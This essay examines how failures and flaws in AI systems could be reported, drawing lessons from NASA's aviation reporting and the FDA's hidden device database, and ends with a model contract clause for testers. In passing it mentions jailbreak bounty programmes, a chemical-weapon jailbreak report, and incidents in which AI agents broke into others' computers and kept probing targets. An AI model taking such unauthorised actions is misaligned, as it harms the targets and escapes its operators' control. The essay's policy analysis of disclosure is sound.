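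When a report describes a hazard that could endanger others, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it, but it can't order a repair. In 2023 Los Angeles airport responded to one alert by promising to enlarge a painted X on pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway. Another alert concerned two charts that showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and the FAA promised to correct them. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and a database that anyone can search, so pilots at one airline can learn from a mistake at another without knowing who made it.

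The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

### Why the counts don't give accident rates

Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, not because flying had become that much safer.

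Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would not show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 runway mistakes in one year and report 10% of them, which gives 100 reports. The next year they make 800 mistakes, but a publicity campaign persuades them to report 20%, which gives 160 reports. Reports would have risen by 60% even though mistakes fell by 20%.

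The immunity also affects which incidents people report, because a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more to gain from filing than one who thinks nobody did. The public database is more selective still, since it includes fewer than 20% of reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Accidents go to a different agency, so the system couldn't produce an accident rate even if people reported every incident.

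It can still show that a particular thing goes wrong and how it happens.

### The hidden device reports

Protected reports can also keep failures from the people who need to know about them, as happened in another American reporting programme. Medical device makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. From 2000, the agency let some manufacturers instead send periodic spreadsheets that the public could not see.

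The programme began as a way to save time. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed it, told KFF Health News for *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that about 15 people had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. A spreadsheet let them look for new problems or sudden increases. At first only a few devices qualified, and the FDA published the list. The list later grew to about 100 devices, and the agency would not release all their names. Manufacturers sent at least 1.1 million reports this way between 2016 and the 2019 KFF Health News investigation.

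Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were among the devices. After one locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. Less than 1% of the reports were public, compared with the 5% of failures assumed to be public in the example of the twenty pilots.

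The FDA said the programme covered well-known problems and let its staff concentrate on new ones. According to the trade site MedTech Dive, it also said the reports weren't public because their format didn't suit the public database. These reasons are believable, but a surgeon choosing a stapler may not know about a problem that is well known to the FDA. Even Robert Califf, who was the agency's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme. A consultant to device makers explained that sales representatives could print out only the public reports, which made an exempted product look better.

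The FDA ended the programme in 2019, as Shuren announced in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. That June it released two decades of records covering 5.7 million incidents, and it later tightened its oversight of staplers. However, KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* reports that 87% of device types could still use a newer form of summary reporting for malfunctions. In this form, one public entry can represent 156 events, and a hurried reader may miss the note that gives the true number.

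NASA conceals the identities of people who submit reports but publishes much of what they report. The FDA kept the contents of reports from the public, although they came from companies that were legally required to report and did not need anonymity. California's confidential incident reports for AI resemble the FDA's programme more than NASA's, because they go to a government office and the public gets only a summary.

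### One flaw report for many developers

In 2025 more than 30 researchers proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in AI models. The lead author, Shayne Longpre, had also led the 2024 safe-harbor paper. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, people at the time either emailed a flaw to the developer and never heard of it again or posted it on social media. The researchers wanted standard report forms and a disclosure centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how the centre could use tags to sort reports. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those about cybersecurity.

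Longpre, Zhu and colleagues turned the idea into software in *FLARE-AI* (2026), after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and researchers who found a flaw affecting several developers had to fill in several forms. There was little evidence that developers shared the reports with competitors, even when the same attack would probably work on the competitors' models.

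FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw from anyone. Reporters must answer six questions and may see up to about 30, depending on whether the flaw has already hurt someone and whether an attacker could use it. They can download the finished report without giving a name, then choose which developers, security agencies and incident databases should get it. The software doesn't store reports centrally by default, partly because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

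Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the tool was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. It also gives reporters no legal protection, so a pilot customer under an NDA could breach their contract by sending a report. Anonymity would also protect reporters less than it does in aviation if only a few customers had the product.

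### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, threats from attackers, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The forum also set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

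The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, and that this has improved their models. It gives no count of flaws shared or repaired, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchanges helped. Early users can't submit reports themselves, and the public doesn't see them. A tool that gets drug doses wrong would probably fall outside the three categories.

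All four developers in the Irregular incidents belonged to the forum or had a division that did, but it was OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face that prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The private channel may also have carried warnings that outsiders don't know about.

After those incidents, a larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a system for reporting AI security failures called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, modelled SAFE on NASA's system. Members would have to report an AI system that entered someone else's computers without permission, exposed confidential information or kept probing a real target after its operator became suspicious. They would also report some near misses.

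A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate" and describe its repairs within 90 days. Google learned of Gemini's break-ins at the end of July 2026. Under this timetable, it would have told SAFE in early August and the public by about the end of August, instead of on 18 September. But Google might have argued that publication wasn't appropriate, which is what it believed at the time.

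SAFE offers no formal safe harbor. It would also respect members' existing contracts, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), so a testing company that had promised its customers secrecy would presumably still need their consent. In August 2026 the proposal was a draft open for comment.

Accascina likes the proposed exchange but points out that it has no equivalent of NASA's role in aviation reporting. The participating organisations would run it, and governments would observe without any control. He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, and says the company whose system failed should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. The device programme supports his view, because keeping its lessons private helped companies sell staplers, which the FDA never intended.

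### Public incident databases

Anyone can already report a failure to the AI Incident Database or to AIAAIC, a similar public collection. Editors review each submission before publishing it. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). NASA receives more than 800 aviation reports in two working days. The comparison is loose because several reports can describe one incident.

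Neither database gives people an incentive to report or any protection if they do. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argues that databases without legal guarantees mostly collect failures that the media have already covered. Such databases also have no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). An editor who receives a report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice can't demand the company's records to find out why.

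ARI, an American advocacy group, and the Federation of American Scientists have proposed a national hub that would accept voluntary reports in confidence. The federation suggests NIST could run it. People filing reports could give their names only to the hub's staff, and the hub would share as much as it safely could with the public. NIST isn't a regulator, so it would be well placed to collect confidential reports, as NASA does from pilots. But NIST left its own red-teaming report unpublished, so the hub would need a legal duty to publish its lessons.

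### Exceptions in contracts

A carve-out is the only one of these mechanisms that directly removes the threat of a contract claim. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose that NDAs for red-teamers allow them to warn governments, as well as other developers whose models have the same weakness. Researchers could also describe their findings publicly, without the exact prompts, once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so the proposal would benefit his own organisation, but he also knows the contracts first-hand.

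Their main examples are the bounty programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in Anthropic's programme need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It isn't clear that a participant could warn another company about an attack that also works on that company's model.

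Anthropic treats jailbreaks for cyberattacks differently, accepting reports on open terms even though the subject is dangerous. Its programme for the Claude Fable 5 model lets anyone report without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because the US government had cut off access to the model over a jailbreak, which gave the company a reason to show that its process was credible.

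The table compares the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Who may report | Protection for the reporter | Who learns of the failure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Anonymity, but no legal protection | Recipients the reporter chooses | Demonstration since July, with few recipients |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Safeguards for intellectual property and limits on use | Other members | In use since 2025 |
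| SAFE | Participating organisations and researchers | Confidentiality, but no safe harbor | SAFE, affected organisations and sometimes the public | Draft published in August |
| Public incident databases | Anyone | Anonymity in some, but no legal protection | Everyone | In use |
| National incident hub | Anyone who volunteers | Name known only to the hub's staff | The hub, with lessons for the public | Proposal |
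| Contract carve-out | Whoever signed the contract | The company gives up its claim | Depends on the clause | Absent from the beta terms compared earlier |

### A model carve-out

A carve-out for a beta or enterprise contract can be short. In the draft below, "the user" is the tester or customer and "the company" is the developer.

1. This clause overrides the rest of the agreement, including any ban on publishing test results or criticising the company.
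2. A safety failure is anything the product does, or fails to do, that harms someone or could reasonably be expected to harm someone if it happened again.
3. The user and its staff may report a safety failure to a public authority, or tell the people it affected, at any time and without asking the company.
4. The user may warn other customers and any incident-reporting body once it has told the company.
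5. The user may tell the public 30 days after telling the company. If the company shows that attackers could exploit the information before a repair is ready, the user will wait up to 90 days.
6. The user may name the product and version, describe the failure and how to avoid it, show the outputs that prove it, and state how many cases it checked.
7. The user may not reveal source code, model weights, training methods, unreleased plans or instructions for causing serious harm, except in confidence to a public authority.
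8. The company may correct errors but may not change or block a report. It will not sue the user, close its account or refuse it future access because of a report that the user honestly and reasonably believed.

The third point follows the federal rule for hospital records software. The delays in the fifth come from the University of California's limit on sponsors and the usual practice in software security. The sixth includes the number of cases because "it left out six allergies" means little unless readers know whether the hospital checked ten summaries or ten thousand.

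Suppose a hospital is piloting an AI tool that writes summaries for patients' family doctors. On 2 March a pharmacist notices that one summary has left out a penicillin allergy. Staff check 400 summaries and find the same fault in six, or 1.5%.

On 3 March the hospital phones the six patients and their doctors, and reports the fault to the health regulator. On 4 March it tells the company and then warns two other hospitals that are using the tool. The company finds that a recent update meant to shorten summaries caused the fault, and that switching off short summaries prevents it. The hospital can pass on this advice because it tells others how to avoid the failure, but not the company's explanation of how the new summarising method works.

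The company releases a repaired version on 16 March. The hospital checks another 400 summaries and finds no missing allergies. It can be fairly confident that the fault is now at most half as common as before, but not that it has gone. If 0.75% of summaries still had the fault, the chance of seeing none in 400 would be 0.9925⁴⁰⁰, or about 5%.

On 3 April it publishes both counts, the version numbers and the advice about short summaries. Under terms like Amazon's for betas, the figure of six in 400 would have been the vendor's confidential information for years.

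The clause wouldn't help if the tool had only wasted people's time, because a useless product isn't a safety failure. A customer that wants to publish an ordinary disappointing result needs a separate right to do so. That right might begin when the product goes on general sale. The clause also couldn't stop one of the six patients from suing the hospital.

### False reports and trade secrets

A competitor could invent a failure, and an honest user could blame the AI for a clerk's typing error. To deal with errors, NASA has experienced analysts read every report, phone people when necessary and treat each report as a lead to check. The model clause gives the company at least 30 days to respond before anything becomes public, and the company can still sue someone who lied.

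However, checking reports takes staff. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad reporting duties would produce so many reports that serious ones would get lost. The FDA had that problem with about 15 reviewers, and it responded with the hidden spreadsheet. NASA set loose requirements for submitting reports, sorted them after they arrived, and chose under a fifth for its database. An AI hub would need enough money to do the same, or its staff would be tempted to use the FDA's approach.

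Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to reporting most failures than developers suggest. The forum's members compete fiercely but still share information about flaws while protecting intellectual property. They do this privately, so their example doesn't prove that publication would be harmless. But the hospital's report describes what the tool got wrong and how often, which a rival could discover by buying the tool.

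A reporting system for AI should differ from NASA's by naming the product and removing only the names of the tester and the customer. NASA removes company names as well as personal ones, which works because the lesson about a misheard radio call is the same at every airline. But a hospital choosing between two AI tools needs to know which one omitted patients' allergies.

### Immunity for negligence

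Commenting on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the deal pilots get, especially after the summer's incidents. Flores also pointed out that controllers can see aircraft on radar, so a pilot who keeps quiet may be caught anyway. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its models.

The objection is valid against immunity for companies, since an injured patient shouldn't lose the right to compensation because the developer reported the failure. But the model clause protects only the user who reports a failure, not the developer. NASA's system likewise gives immunity to individuals, and only from the regulator's penalties for accidental violations.

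The closest equivalent to the pilot is an engineer at an AI company who connects a test environment to the internet by mistake. That engineer may be the first to know and has a strong reason to hope nobody notices. A promise not to punish accidental errors reported within ten days could lead the engineer to disclose the mistake sooner, while leaving the company liable for any damage. The promise would not cover deliberate violations or concealment, which are also excluded for pilots.

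Developers also worry about liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some may ignore reports because a written record could help someone prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the developer now called SpaceXAI a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have feared lawsuits, or it may have had too few staff to handle reports. A rule that counted unanswered reports against a company in court would remove the legal advantage of leaving them unread.

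### Will people report?

Allowing people to report failures may not by itself lead to many more reports. Screenshots did not become more common in medical journals after the federal ban on gag clauses, and the incident databases have few entries although anyone can contribute. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the existing reporting channels. Filling in the forms to notify a dozen developers about one flaw could take a day or more.

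The aviation system also started slowly. People in the industry were sceptical of it at first, according to AOPA, but monthly reports have since grown about 22-fold. Air traffic grew over the same period, so trust can't explain all of the increase. Unlike AI testers, pilots also get protection from a penalty they might well have faced. A beta tester who has broken no rule doesn't need immunity and may want a different reward, such as a bounty, public credit or just a reply.

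People who report incidents to NASA get proof of receipt and can read in its newsletter what others have learned. An AI developer could similarly acknowledge each tester's report, tell the tester when the fault is fixed, and publish a list of repairs. It could also put a reporting link next to each answer in the product, so that a nurse who notices that an answer omits an allergy doesn't have to work out which of several inboxes to use.
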